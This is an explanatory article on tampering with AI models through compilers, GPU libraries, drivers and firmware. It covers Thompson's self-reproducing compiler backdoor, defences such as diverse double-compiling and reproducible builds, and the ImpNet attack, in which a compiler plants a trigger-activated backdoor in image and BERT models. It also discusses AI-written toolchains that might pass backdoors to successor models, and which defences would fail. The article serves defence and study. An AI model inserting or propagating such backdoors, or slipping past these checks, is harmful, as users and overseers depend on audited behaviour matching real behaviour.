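# Tampering below the model: compilers, GPU kernels, numerical libraries and firmware as threats to model integrity

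## The layers between a model and the chip

A trained neural network is stored as a file of numbers called weights. To produce an answer, a computer combines the weights with an input in a long series of multiplications and additions. Several layers of software and firmware sit between the file and the circuits that do this arithmetic. Different companies and volunteers write these layers, and few users of a model ever look at them, but every answer depends on all of them. Tampering below the model means altering one of these layers while the weights file, the training data and the model's own source code look exactly as they should.

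In 1984 Ken Thompson showed that a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, can plant hidden behaviour in a program whose source code is clean. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to neural networks and concluded that a secure model needs provenance, a verifiable record of origin, for its compiler and hardware as well as for its data and architecture.

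### One matrix multiplication

Most of a network's arithmetic is matrix multiplication. Given a list of inputs x and a grid of weights W, the computer works out, for every column j of the grid,

y_j = Σ_i x_i W_ij

and passes the list y on to the next step. In PyTorch, a widely used framework for building and training networks, a programmer writes this as `y = x @ W`. On an Nvidia graphics processor (GPU), that short line can set all of the following in motion.

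| Layer | Example | Who writes it | Can outsiders read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | PyTorch | Open-source project with corporate and volunteer contributors | Yes |
| Model compiler | TorchInductor with Triton; TVM; XLA | Mostly open-source projects; some commercial vendors | Mostly |
| Numerical library | cuBLAS | Nvidia | No |
| Driver, user part | CUDA driver | Nvidia | No |
| Driver, privileged part | Nvidia's Linux modules | Nvidia | Yes, since 2022 |
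| GPU firmware | GSP firmware | Nvidia | No |
| Chip | H100, Blackwell | Nvidia and its manufacturers | No |

PyTorch checks that x and W are compatible, then passes the operation to a GPU kernel, a small program that runs on the graphics processor and performs one operation. A GPU kernel is different from the operating-system kernel, which is the privileged core of Linux or Windows. Unless the programmer asks for compilation, the GPU runs a separate GPU kernel for each operation in the code (PyTorch, 2026). A malicious copy of the framework could send any operation to the wrong routine. But the source is public and much of the installed package is readable text, so an outsider has a fair chance of finding the change by comparing the two.

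Running a model as many separate GPU kernels wastes time, because each kernel takes time to start and writes its result to memory for the next one to fetch. A model compiler reduces this waste by merging neighbouring operations as it translates the model's whole graph of operations into code for a particular chip. In PyTorch's compiler, TorchDynamo captures the graph, AOT Autograd adds the backward pass needed for training, and TorchInductor generates the code. For GPUs from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, TorchInductor relies on Triton, a language and compiler from OpenAI.

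The translation goes through several intermediate representations, which are forms of the program between source code and machine code. PyTorch's guide to Triton follows a simple addition through them. The first, Triton-IR, is not specific to any chip. Triton-GPU IR adds details of how the data is spread across the chip's cores. The program then becomes LLVM-IR, the format of a widely used open compiler toolkit, then PTX, Nvidia's low-level instruction language, and finally the binary that the GPU executes. Other model compilers work in much the same way. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a front end that optimises the graph without regard to hardware and a back end that fits the result to the chip.

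A malicious model compiler could add operations at any of these stages that the model's author never wrote. The compiler is unusual in handling the whole path from the model's input to its output, so it could make the output depend on the input in a new way. Clifford and colleagues note that once the compiler has packed everything into a single binary, it is very hard for a defender to reconstruct the original graph.

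For a large, plain matrix multiplication, the compiler will often call a numerical library, a collection of ready-made routines for standard arithmetic, instead of generating a GPU kernel itself. Nvidia's library, cuBLAS, contains many GPU kernels for the same job and picks one using rules of thumb based on the size of the matrices, the number format and the chip. Tampered routines could return wrong products, but they would normally have less context than a model compiler. A routine receives matrices and their dimensions, with no label for the model they belong to or the question a user has asked. General damage is therefore easier to imagine here than a precisely aimed change.

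The GPU does not start work until the driver, the software through which a computer controls a device, sends it commands. Nvidia's driver has two parts. *NVIDIA Transitions Fully Towards Open-Source GPU Kernel Modules* (Armstrong, 2024) reports that Nvidia opened the source code of the privileged part, which runs in the operating-system kernel, in May 2022, and that the Grace Hopper and Blackwell platforms work only with the open version. This provides limited transparency because the user part is still closed. That part translates a program's requests into hardware commands, writes them into memory and notifies the GPU without going through the operating-system kernel. In *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight*, Yan, Karlin and Grant (2026) had to modify the open part to pause the program at each notification before they could read the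 commands.

A malicious user part could submit different code or data from what the program asked for. The privileged part has wider powers because, according to *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), it allocates the GPU's memory and sets up the tables that keep each program's data separate. A malicious version could therefore read or rewrite anything the GPU holds, including the weights.

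Firmware sits below the driver. It is software, stored in a device or loaded onto it, that starts and manages the device beneath the operating system. Recent Nvidia GPUs contain a small processor for this, the GPU System Processor (GSP). According to NVIDIA's *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware*, the GSP's firmware comes with the driver and runs by default. It takes over start-up and management tasks that the driver used to perform on the CPU. Nvidia ships this firmware as binary images, so nobody outside the company can read its source code. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* reports one such delivery to the Linux project.

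*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reports that on Nvidia's Hopper generation, another small processor checks Nvidia's digital signature before it starts the GSP firmware. This check blocks firmware that Nvidia hasn't signed, but it doesn't show what Nvidia's own firmware does. Gu's team had to infer the roles of these processors from patents and from intercepted traffic between the driver and the GPU. Those roles suggest that malicious firmware might do roughly what a malicious privileged driver might do, but hidden from the operating system. At the lowest layer, the chip, a flaw built into the circuits could corrupt the arithmetic itself, and inspecting the software would not reveal it.

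### Same weights, different answers

All this fits into one line. Let G be the model's graph of operations, W its weights, C the model compiler, E everything that executes the compiled program, and x the input. Then

answer = E( C(G, W), x )

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and anyone who recomputes it can tell whether the file has changed. A hash of the weights depends only on W, so replacing C or E may change the answer without changing the hash. An audit of the training data is an even less direct check on the answer, because the data influence it only through W.

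Even an untampered compiler produces a program that differs from the model file. Chen and colleagues compiled a toy model that computes ((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1)/√1.0, which the compiler correctly simplified to 0.1x + 0.2. The constant 0.2 appears nowhere in the original model, so a check of the original weights no longer covers all the numbers in use.

Accidents show that the layers below a model can change its answers. Nvidia's *cuBLAS Patches* lists many faults that gave incorrect matrix products. One affected Blackwell and Rubin GPUs when other work ran on the same GPU at the same time. It had been present since version 12.8 of Nvidia's CUDA toolkit, and Nvidia issued the repair for versions 12.9 to 13.4. A commercial service had a similar problem. According to Anthropic's account, reported by InfoQ (2025), a latent bug in the XLA compiler for Google's TPU chips affected requests to Claude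 Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Two other infrastructure faults were active in the same period, and Anthropic serves Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, so users' complaints varied by platform and did not suggest a single cause.

Researchers have also deliberately changed a model's behaviour without changing its file. In *DiffusionHijack*, You, Zheng and colleagues (2026) altered the random-number routine beneath three versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion and could make it reproduce images of their choosing, while the model file stayed bit-for-bit identical to the official release. They call the attack inherently undetectable. That is fair for checks on the weights but too strong in general, because someone could inspect the altered package, and a user who requested the same picture twice with fresh randomness and got two identical images would have reason to be suspicious.

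A hash check also covers only the file at the moment of checking, while the GPU works from a copy in its own memory. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes how an attacker with access to that memory could change the weights after verification or while they load. Checking again during operation would reduce this risk but would not protect against a bad compiler.

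Untampered software stacks can round differently, which makes it harder to detect tampering by comparing their answers. NVIDIA does not guarantee bit-identical results from the same cuBLAS function on different GPU generations, so a mismatch in the last digits does not prove tampering.

### Three effects, and when they enter

The crudest effect is a general loss of quality. Lin and colleagues altered library code in GPU memory and cut the accuracy of models running in PyTorch from as much as 80% to 0%. Anyone who tested such a model would notice at once. Anthropic's compiler bug is more instructive for defenders, because reports of a modest decline are hard to distinguish from ordinary complaints.

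A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, which is an input or circumstance the attacker chooses. The backdoor that Clifford and colleagues added during compilation worked every time the trigger was present and did not reduce accuracy on clean inputs. Ordinary testing is very unlikely to find such a backdoor, because a tester would have to hit on the trigger by luck. Methods that search the weights for backdoors also miss this one, because it is in the compiled program.

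The third effect is a lasting change in the weights. Training adjusts them in small steps,

W ← W − ηg

where g, the gradient, gives the direction in which the model's error grows and η is the size of the step. The same kinds of compilers, libraries and GPU kernels compute g. If one of them returns a wrong gradient, the error goes into W, and later steps build on it. The data can be spotless throughout. In earlier work that Clifford and colleagues cite, Shumailov and others planted backdoors by changing only the order in which training examples reached the model. The success rate ranged from 16% to 91%, far less reliable than the compiler backdoor.

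A backdoor can therefore enter during training or during inference, when a finished model answers questions. Tampering during inference lasts only as long as the altered software stays in place. The effect disappears when the same weights run on a clean machine, which gives defenders a way to look for it. Retraining the model does not help, because a malicious compiler can add the backdoor again at the next compilation. Tampering during training alters the weights themselves, so the effect persists on clean machines. A hash taken after training does not reveal the change, because it is computed from the altered weights. Inspecting the weights might reveal it, but the conclusive test, a second training run on trustworthy equipment, costs about as much as the first.

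### Who could reach these layers

A supplier has the easiest access, since it writes the code. The customer relies on Nvidia's honesty and security for everything in the table that outsiders cannot read, and a signature does not protect against whoever holds the signing key. Smaller suppliers have this access too. Two of the three scenarios that Clifford and colleagues consider involve such a supplier: a user downloads a model that someone else has compiled, or installs a compiler as a binary without checking it against its source.

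In their remaining scenario, a contributor offers an open-source compiler a useful new component with something hidden in it. The attack would succeed only if the project's reviewers missed the hidden part. A malicious package maintainer, or a thief who has taken over a maintainer's account, does not need to pass that review. Outsiders can also attack without a maintainer's access. In the 2022 compromise of a PyTorch dependency, which *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) cites, attackers published their own package under the dependency's name, and users' machines installed it instead of the genuine one. The attackers stole login keys and did not alter any model's results, though code that runs inside the framework's process could do either.

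An insider works for the company that trains or serves the model, or for the cloud provider that owns the machines. Gu and colleagues describe the threat model for Nvidia's confidential computing, which uses encryption and attestation (signed statements from the hardware about the software it has loaded) to protect customers from their own provider. In that threat model, an insider may control the host machine's operating system, its start-up firmware and its management controller (a separate small computer on the server's motherboard), and may load different firmware onto the GPU. These are dangers to plan for, not recorded incidents.

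Another user of the same machine starts with much less access, only permission to run ordinary programs on a shared GPU. Lin and colleagues showed that this can be enough by inducing errors in the GPU's memory, escaping the limits on their own program and altering the code of someone else's program. They demonstrated the attack on one workstation model, the RTX A6000, with memory error correction switched off. They found that two cloud providers offered A6000 and A4000 GPUs with error correction off by default. They did not attack server-class GPUs with stacked memory and knew of no such attack on them.

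Finally, an attacker with physical access can remove or replace a GPU, or intercept the traffic between it and the main processor. Nvidia's design for confidential computing accounts for these attacks, but not for someone opening the chip's package to probe the connections inside. Gu and colleagues consider such probing difficult and quite likely to destroy the chip.

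## Thompson's compiler attack and the defence by independent rebuilding

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) showed that tampering in a framework or compiler can be completely invisible in its source code, which is the most natural place to look for it. A computer runs a binary that another program made from the source, and that other program can insert the tampering.

### A backdoor with no source code

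Thompson began with the puzzle of writing a program whose only output is an exact copy of its own source code. Such programs can contain any amount of extra material, which they also copy.

He then showed that a compiler's binary can hold something its source does not. Programmers usually write a C compiler in C, so each version of the compiler compiles the next. Thompson's example was \v, the code for the vertical tab character. At first the programmer has to state in the source that \v means character number 11. Once a compiler has that rule, the programmer can replace the 11 in the source with \v itself, and everything still works. Thompson called this "as close to a 'learning' program as I have seen". The number 11 is no longer in the source, but it remains in the binary, which passes it on to every later version.

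Thompson changed the C compiler so that it added a second password, known to him, whenever it compiled the Unix login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have spotted this, so he added a second change that made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled the C compiler. He compiled this source once, installed the binary and restored the clean source. From then on, the binary put both changes back each time it compiled the clean source, and the login program kept its extra password "with no trace in source anywhere".

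A little notation from Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, makes the trick easier to see. Write c(s, b) for the binary that comes from compiling source s with compiler binary b. Let s be the compiler's clean source, b an honest binary of that compiler and b′ Thompson's. Then

c(s, b) = b  and  c(s, b′) = b′

In Thompson's attack, both the clean compiler binary and the tampered one, b′, reproduce themselves when they compile the same clean source. A user who starts with b′ therefore can't remove the tampering by rebuilding from that source.

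An auditor can therefore draw conclusions about a binary from its source code only if they also have reason to trust the compiler, the compiler that built that compiler, and so on. Thompson went further: "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that he could equally have picked an assembler or a chip's microcode, and that tampering is harder to detect at lower levels.

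Accepting only source code and compiling it locally does not protect a user whose compiler is already compromised. Interpreted languages don't avoid the problem, because the interpreter is also a binary. A skilled person could find the extra instructions by reading the compiler's binary, but industrial compilers are huge, and Thompson's version also tampered with the disassembler, the tool for reading binaries.

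Paul Karger and Roger Schell had described the attack before Thompson's lecture, in a 1974 security evaluation of the Multics operating system for the US Air Force. Thompson credited the report but could not find the reference. He also tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs. Wheeler long believed that the group had noticed nothing, but he later corrected this on *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. A bug made the compiler grow by one byte each time the group recompiled it. They noticed this and experimented until the self-copying broke, though Thompson was not sure they ever understood what they had broken. The attack worked but was fragile. It also depends on matching a pattern in the compiler's source code, which changes from version to version. Wheeler warns defenders not to rely on either weakness.

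### Checking one compiler with another

Henry Spencer suggested a defence in a very short posting in 1998. Wheeler worked it out in detail, proved it and named it diverse double-compiling.

Suppose a user has A, a binary of the small C compiler tcc, and s, the source code from which A was supposedly compiled. The user also has T, an unrelated C compiler such as GCC, the standard compiler on Linux. In the simplest case, where tcc's developers used tcc to compile itself, the test goes like this.

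| Step | What the user does | If A is honest | If A is Thompson's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal | Compile s with A | Result is A | Result is A |
| Stage 1 | Compile s with T | An honest compiler, A₁ | The same A₁ |
| Stage 2 | Compile s with A₁ | A₂ | The same A₂ |
| Comparison | Compare A₂ with A, bit by bit | Identical | Different |

The rehearsal confirms that the user has the right source, settings and tools, but it does not detect a compromised compiler, which would also pass.

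Stage 1 of Wheeler's method produces a binary, A₁, that will look nothing like A, because GCC and tcc turn the same source into different instructions, but it should behave like A. If two C compilers translate a program that prints the result of 2 + 2, the two binaries will differ and both will print 4. Here the program is a compiler, and its output is another binary. A₁ and an untampered A are differently built copies of one program, so they must give the same output when given the same input, s. Thompson's extra rules are in neither s nor T, so they cannot get into A₂, and comparing A₂ with A exposes them.

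If an older version of tcc had produced A, the user would compile the older version's source with T at stage 1, and then use the result to compile s. This method covers compilers that do not build themselves, but the user has to review two sets of source code.

If A₂ and A are identical, A does what s specifies, provided that several assumptions hold. T must handle every language feature s uses as s requires. The compiler that s describes must be deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, but T need not be. T, the machine it runs on and the program that compares the files must contain nothing hidden that would affect this job. Wheeler proved this result formally, and also proved that an honest compiler passes under normal conditions. If the binaries differ, at least one assumption is false, but the test doesn't identify which, and the cause may be innocent.

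Wheeler's method makes source review worthwhile again, but a match does not show that the source is harmless. In 2016 it emerged that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was quietly adding telemetry calls to the programs it compiled. Wheeler gives this as an example of something his method would not typically catch.

Using T to check A makes the attacker's job much harder, because the attacker must have corrupted both compilers in matching ways, and the defender can choose T after the attack. If the defender instead dropped A and used T for everything, they would only have moved their trust from A to T. T can be slow, obscure or even secret, since it only has to compile one program correctly. An old compiler is a particularly good choice, because its developers could hardly have prepared it for a compiler that did not exist yet.

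A more technical worry is that two independently written compilers might share an error, which Wheeler accepts his test would miss. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programs that different people had written to the same specification failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. But a backdoor that copies itself is so elaborate that two unconnected teams are very unlikely to write the same one by accident.

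Wheeler's own trials show how much ordinary bugs can interfere with the check. When he first checked tcc with GCC, the binaries did not match. After a long search, he found two causes. tcc mishandled a conversion between number sizes that its own source relied on, and it stored certain 10-byte numbers in 12 bytes, leaving arbitrary data in the last two. After he patched both faults, the binaries matched exactly.

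The next trial included a compiler known to be malicious. Goerigk, a researcher on compiler verification, had written two small Lisp compilers, one clean and one containing a version of Thompson's attack. Both could regenerate themselves from the clean source. Wheeler's procedure reproduced the clean binary but not the malicious one, and the differences between the two revealed special treatment of a login program.

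To try the method on a large compiler, Wheeler checked GCC 3.0.4 with Intel's compiler. He had hoped to test a binary already in use, but the Linux distribution Fedora had not recorded enough about its build to recreate it, so he built a new copy of GCC instead. The results differed at first, partly because GCC's build process reused a library from an earlier stage, contrary to its main instructions. After he corrected this, the files were identical. The trial showed that the method works on a large compiler, but not that any copy of GCC in public use was free of tampering.

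The GNU Mes developers, who maintain a small C compiler, were the first people other than Wheeler known to use his method. They rebuilt the compiler on three Linux distributions with three major versions of GCC, and later with tcc, and got the same binary every time. Wheeler considers the gain in confidence real but limited, because the distributions share many components and most of the runs used GCC.

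### Rebuilding what people download

Wheeler's trouble with Fedora was a common one. Few projects kept records good enough for a stranger to repeat their builds. The reproducible-builds movement tries to change that. A build is reproducible if the same source and tools always give the same binary, bit for bit. Dietrich and White (2026), in *No Snake Oil*, write the requirement as

src₁ = src₂ ⇒ build₁(src₁) = build₂(src₂)

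where build₁ and build₂ are two independent builds. If an attacker has broken into a project's build server and added something there, anyone who rebuilds the program elsewhere will get a different file. Most mismatches have duller causes, such as the time of the build or the order in which the computer listed the files.

Reproducible builds alone do not defeat Thompson's attack. If everyone rebuilds with the same bad compiler, they will all get the same bad binary, so comparing their results will not reveal the tampering. Kenichiro Muto and Kuniyasu Suzaki make a similar point in a paper that Reproducible Builds (2026) summarised in June. They propose adding a tamper-evident record of the files that the original build opened.

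Debian, a large volunteer-run Linux distribution, has made most of its packages reproducible over years of work. According to *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026), 24% of its packages were reproducible in the first mass rebuild in September 2013, and 67% by January 2014. In the trixie release, the figure is about 96%. These numbers come from test builds under controlled conditions. A newer service, reproduce.debian.net, tries to recreate the files that Debian distributes. Reproducible Builds (2026) stressed in May that only this kind of test can reveal a compromised build system, since two matching test builds are no evidence about a distributed file that was built elsewhere.

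That month, Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian's software now keeps a new package out of the testing branch, where the next release is prepared, if the service cannot reproduce it. The software also blocks updates that make an existing package unreproducible. Gevers (2026) added in a follow-up message that there would be exceptions. Borisov reported reproducibility rates above 98% on every type of processor in *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing*.

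These rebuilds protect a user only if somebody acts on the results. In June, Reproducible Builds described a demonstration that automates this step. Before a Debian machine installs a package, it requests signed confirmation from two independent rebuilders that they got the same file.

Reproducibility can also be lost over time. Denise Nanni and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that the F-Droid store had earlier confirmed as reproducible. Reproducible Builds (2026) reported in July that 83% could still be built and that 94% of those came out identical, or about 78% of the total. Most failures happened because something the app depended on had disappeared, so anyone who may want to check a model's software stack in five years should archive the tools now.

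### Starting from 357 bytes

Diverse double-compiling checks an existing compiler, while bootstrapping removes the need for an inherited binary. The builder starts with a program small enough to read in full, uses it to build a slightly more capable tool, and repeats the process until they have a modern compiler. If the builder uses no old compiler at any step, none can pass Thompson's rules on to the new one.

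GNU Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* announced in 2023 that Guix, another Linux distribution, had rooted more than 22,000 packages in a program of 357 bytes. The chain runs roughly like this:

hex0 → M2-Planet → Mes → tcc → GCC 2.95.3 → GCC 4.9.4 → everything else

The source of hex0 is a commented text file of two-digit numbers, each standing for one byte of the program. A reader can check the binary against it by hand, which is why GNU Guix counts the binary itself as source. The chain then has to pass through very old software, because building GCC has required a C++ compiler since 2013.

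In the announced version, a separate binary of about 25 MiB, some 70,000 times the size of the 357-byte seed, still ran the first builds. The developers also listed the Linux kernel among their unsolved problems. Guix has since extended the approach to other languages, and Desde Linux's *GNU Guix 1.5 arrives with support for RISC-V, GNU Hurd, and more* lists the compilers for Zig and Mono.

New processors are awkward to bootstrap. GCC gained support for RISC-V, an open processor design, only after it already depended on C++, so developers had to add RISC-V support to an older version by hand. AI accelerators are even harder to bootstrap because they have no simple old compilers to start from.

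Huberdeau (2026), in *A fully reproducible C toolchain rooted on POSIX shell*, offers another starting point. His C compiler, pnut, can build itself and then tcc using only readable source and a standard Unix shell. Many independent shells exist, so a defender could repeat the build on several and compare the results. Josefsson (2026) replied that he was looking into packaging pnut for Debian, where it might one day help bootstrap the whole distribution.

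All these methods still run on some chip. Wheeler thinks his technique could in principle extend to hardware, but chips are harder to compare than files. Chip designers also often lack the legal right to inspect the internals of the components they license.

### How much of a machine-learning stack can outsiders rebuild?

The best evidence on rebuilding the Python packages around a model comes from Dietrich and White. They collected 12,180 popular releases from PyPI, the main registry of Python packages, and excluded 1,731 with compiled parts, because such packages are hard to reproduce and neither of the two rebuilding tools they used handles them. Of the remaining 10,449, macaron rebuilt 68.0% and oss-rebuild rebuilt 56.5%. Only 15.4% of macaron's rebuilds and 19.1% of oss-rebuild's were identical to the published packages.

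Many of the differences were harmless. A comparison program that allows for such differences accepted 60.2% and 78.9% of rebuilds that used the same source as the original. That is a large improvement, but users have to trust the program's rules for what counts as harmless, which a bit-by-bit comparison doesn't need.

PyTorch contains a lot of C++ and CUDA code (CUDA is Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs), so it belongs with the packages that the study set aside. No published study appears to have measured how well outsiders can reproduce PyTorch's official binaries, or CUDA software in general. Lamb's (2025) *Free software activities in September 2025* does list reproducibility patches for llama.cpp, which runs language models on ordinary computers, and for a documentation package of ROCm, AMD's largely open counterpart to CUDA.

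Whether outsiders can rebuild the layers below depends mainly on whether the source is public. They could rebuild TVM, XLA and Triton with enough effort, but not Nvidia's closed layers, such as cuBLAS. Even the GPU kernels that Triton generates go through a closed Nvidia program before they reach the chip. Users can compare hashes of their copies of cuBLAS, but a match shows only that Nvidia sent them all the same file.

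Wheeler points out that a supplier who will not publish its source can show it to a third party whom both sides trust, and the third party can rebuild the software. Nvidia could do this for cuBLAS without giving its customers the code. Customers would have to trust the auditor, but that is still better than relying on Nvidia's word alone.

Reproducible packaging can give a user a trustworthy copy of a model compiler, but it doesn't verify what the compiler produces. The compiler turns the user's model into another binary, often on the user's own machine, and there may be no published copy to compare it with. The user could compile the model again with an independently built copy of the compiler and compare the results. But some model compilers choose between GPU kernels by timing them, so two runs can produce different programs even without tampering.

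One can also think of training as a build, with data and code as the source and the weights as the binary. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes that making a training pipeline reproducible in this sense is "difficult but not impossible". Even then, a second training run would not reveal tampering in the first if both used the same tampered compiler, just as rebuilding a program with Thompson's compiler reproduces the backdoor.

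### Could an AI toolchain corrupt its successors?

The ImpNet researchers compare their backdoor with Thompson's attack in Light Blue Touchpaper's *ML models must also think about trusting trust*. The comparison fits the first half of his attack well. In both cases the compiler inserts the backdoor, but ImpNet starts from a clean model file instead of a clean login program. The comparison doesn't extend to the second half, because neither ImpNet nor the other published attacks on model compilers reproduce themselves.

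A C compiler can compile the next C compiler, but a model compiler's output isn't used to build the next model compiler, which is mostly built with an ordinary C++ compiler. A user who suspects their copy of TVM can therefore remove any backdoor it inserted by rebuilding TVM from clean source and compiling the model again. They need diverse double-compiling only if they also suspect the C++ compiler.

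A loop becomes conceivable if AI systems write the tools that train their successors. Say that model M₁ writes a set of GPU kernels K₁, engineers use K₁ to train M₂, and M₂ then writes K₂:

M₁ → K₁ → M₂ → K₂ → …

For this to work like Thompson's attack, a hidden fault in K₁ would have to change M₂ so that M₂ put an equivalent fault into K₂. Researchers have shown that a compiler can add a backdoor to a model, and that interference with training can leave one in the weights. The full loop is conjecture, because no published experiment appears to have shown a model trained with tampered tools writing the same tampering into new ones.

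Still, there are reasons to take it seriously. Thompson said that any program which handles other programs could have served his purpose, and a model that writes compilers is such a program. Its weights are also much harder to audit than C code. *Reflections on Trusting Trust & AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a neural network in effect executes code, and that a backdoor in it will remain a risk until someone can fully reverse-engineer the weights. Thompson had to remove his rules from the source to hide them, a step that weights don't require because they have no readable source. His rules also looked for a fixed pattern, while a capable model might be able to pass on a backdoor without one.

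The main argument against a fault persisting across generations of models is that training copies far less exactly than Thompson's program did, since the data, network design and code all change between generations. Thompson's program reproduced itself exactly, and a one-byte error still eventually defeated it. If a fault had a 90% chance of surviving each generation, it would have about a 35% chance of surviving ten. The 90% is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the real figure, and the calculation does not cover a model that deliberately renewed the fault.

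The tools are also easier to check than the model that wrote them. An AI system writes a compiler or GPU kernel as source code, which people can read, test and compare with older versions. Thompson's attack needed a binary that kept the rules after he had removed them from the source, but in the AI loop the fault would have to appear in new source code every time, giving reviewers another chance to catch it. The LessWrong post predicts, without giving an argument, that for the foreseeable future an advanced AI system will be unable to hide its weights from a defender the way Thompson's compiler hid its rules.

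The case against is stronger on present evidence, but AI-written tools could weaken the existing defences even if no such loop ever forms. Diverse double-compiling needs a second compiler that is independent of the first. If one model has written both compilers, and perhaps the tests as well, they may share a fault, deliberate or not, and agreement between them is much weaker evidence that either is sound. Wheeler's advice about old compilers applies here too, because a laboratory that keeps a working toolchain from before its models began to write such code will have something independent to compare the new one with.

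## Backdoors added by a malicious compiler or training library

ImpNet, by Clifford and colleagues, was the first full demonstration of a Thompson-style backdoor added by a model compiler. Other researchers had already put backdoors into training data, weights and network designs. Two teams had also altered models after compilation, one by editing the compiled binary and the other by changing the weights of a running model. In ImpNet, the compiler adds the backdoor after every check on the data and the training is over.

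### A condition in the compiled graph

Clifford's team modified TVM, a compiler common in industry. They assumed the attacker controls the whole compiler, or at least the part that produces code for one kind of chip.

The modified compiler adds a small test to the model's graph of operations. Let f be the program that an honest compiler would have produced, and y* an answer of the attacker's choosing. The tampered program computes

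f′(x) = y* if the input x contains the trigger

f′(x) = f(x) if it does not

All the weights inside f are genuine. The choice between f(x) and y* is new, and nothing in the model file corresponds to it.

In tests on an image model and a text model, ImpNet's triggered inputs produced the attacker's answer 100% of the time. The models lost no accuracy on clean inputs, and the effect on speed and memory was negligible. BadNets, an early attack that poisons the training data, averaged 92.7% success and reduced accuracy by 2.4%, though Clifford's team warn that such figures come from different models and datasets. Two earlier attacks on image models also reached 100% with almost no loss of accuracy, so ImpNet is more notable for where it places the backdoor than for its effectiveness.

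In the text demonstration, a classifier built on BERT, a language model from 2018, flagged a violent passage as harmful but accepted it when the trigger was present. The study did not cover models that generate text, though the compiler handles their graphs in much the same way.

### Which defences would find it

Clifford and colleagues reviewed the known defences against backdoors and concluded that none would reliably stop ImpNet. They based this on reasoning about how each defence works and reported no measurements to support it.

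Many defences inspect the weights for anomalies, or prune and retrain them. Others filter suspicious examples out of the training data. These defences do not work here because the backdoor is in neither the weights nor the training data.

Trigger search looks for an input that makes the model misbehave. Some versions analyse the weights and fail for the same reason as before. Others only test inputs, so their chances depend on how many triggers are possible. Clifford's team put the image trigger at 300 bits, or about 10⁹⁰ possibilities, which is far too many to try. They conservatively estimated the text trigger at just over 22 bits, or between four and five million possibilities. It did not occur anywhere in Wikipedia, so ordinary testing would almost certainly miss it. But a determined defender who knew what style of trigger to look for could run five million short texts through a classifier.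 The team's description of ImpNet as undetectable from outside is therefore much more convincing for images than for text.

Input filtering is more promising. Compressing an image or adding random noise before the model receives it could disable ImpNet in the form the team built. The filter also reduces accuracy somewhat, and the team do not expect it to stop an attacker who has prepared for it. They suggest a variation in which the defender runs the model twice, once on the original input and once with slight noise added. Completely different answers would suggest a backdoor. This doubles the computation for every answer, because the two runs have to stay separate, and it has the same weakness against a prepared attacker. It might suit a system where safety matters more than efficiency. The team are more pessimistic about monitoring the outputs of the model's inner layers, because they think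 a careful attacker could evade it.

Metamorphic testing looks for compiler bugs by changing a model in ways that should not affect its behaviour, compiling both versions and checking that their outputs agree. It would not detect ImpNet, because the test inputs would not contain the trigger.

A digital signature does not help if the signer's own compiler is malicious, because the backdoored output would still have a valid signature. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) similarly argues that authenticating the source of a model file does not establish how the model will behave.

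Auditing the compiler's source code can help if the attacker openly contributed the malicious part as a new component, but not if the user's compiler binary doesn't match its source. Automated tools may miss a backdoor because they look for programming errors such as buffer overflows, which a backdoor need not contain. Someone would have to read the code line by line, which Clifford's team say rarely happens with tools this complex.

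The last proposal is to compile each layer of the network separately. The compiler would then never handle the model's true input and final output together, so it could not connect them directly. The team think an attacker could get around this as well. Using a different compiler for each layer would make the attack harder, but they advise against it because it would also give attackers more compilers to target, and a single compromised compiler at the first layer could still do a lot of damage.

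### Looking inside the binary

Since the backdoor is in the compiled program, a defender could look for it there. Clifford and colleagues tried this on the BERT model, which they had compiled for an x86 processor. They used Ghidra, a US National Security Agency tool that turns machine code back into human-readable code.

The backdoor left the program's top-level structure unchanged but altered one function lower down. That function called three extra functions, which added about 600 lines to its 12,000, in a program of several tens of thousands of lines. The names of the new functions would not have revealed the backdoor, and 114 functions in the same binary had only generic names. The team concluded that detection is intractable in general but possible for someone who already knows the attack.

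They knew where to look, but a defender who didn't could still narrow the search to those 600 lines by comparing the suspect binary with one from a trusted compiler. TVM can also store the model's graph in a readable file for a separate program to interpret, which gives a defender a much better chance than a single binary does.

The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) recommends keeping a reference copy of the intended graph and comparing the exported model with it. This comparison needs few resources and finds obvious additions, but it can miss logic that an attacker has spread through the network. Human reviewers may not do better. In one user study cited in the survey, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an extra branch in a network. It is also unclear how well automated detectors work on compiler backdoors, because the standard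 benchmarks include hardly any.

### Is provenance the only reliable answer?

Clifford's team argue that the only solution is "true provenance in model compilation". *Inserting a Backdoor into a Machine-Learning System* (Schneier, 2022) quotes Ross Anderson, one of the team, as wanting assurance for the model, the compiler, the training data and the order of that data, "in short, everything".

A provenance record can accurately list a malicious compiler, so it is useful only when someone can also check that compiler, for example by rebuilding it independently from reviewed source. Rebuilding would expose a tampered TVM binary, but not a backdoor that reviewers had accepted into TVM's official source.

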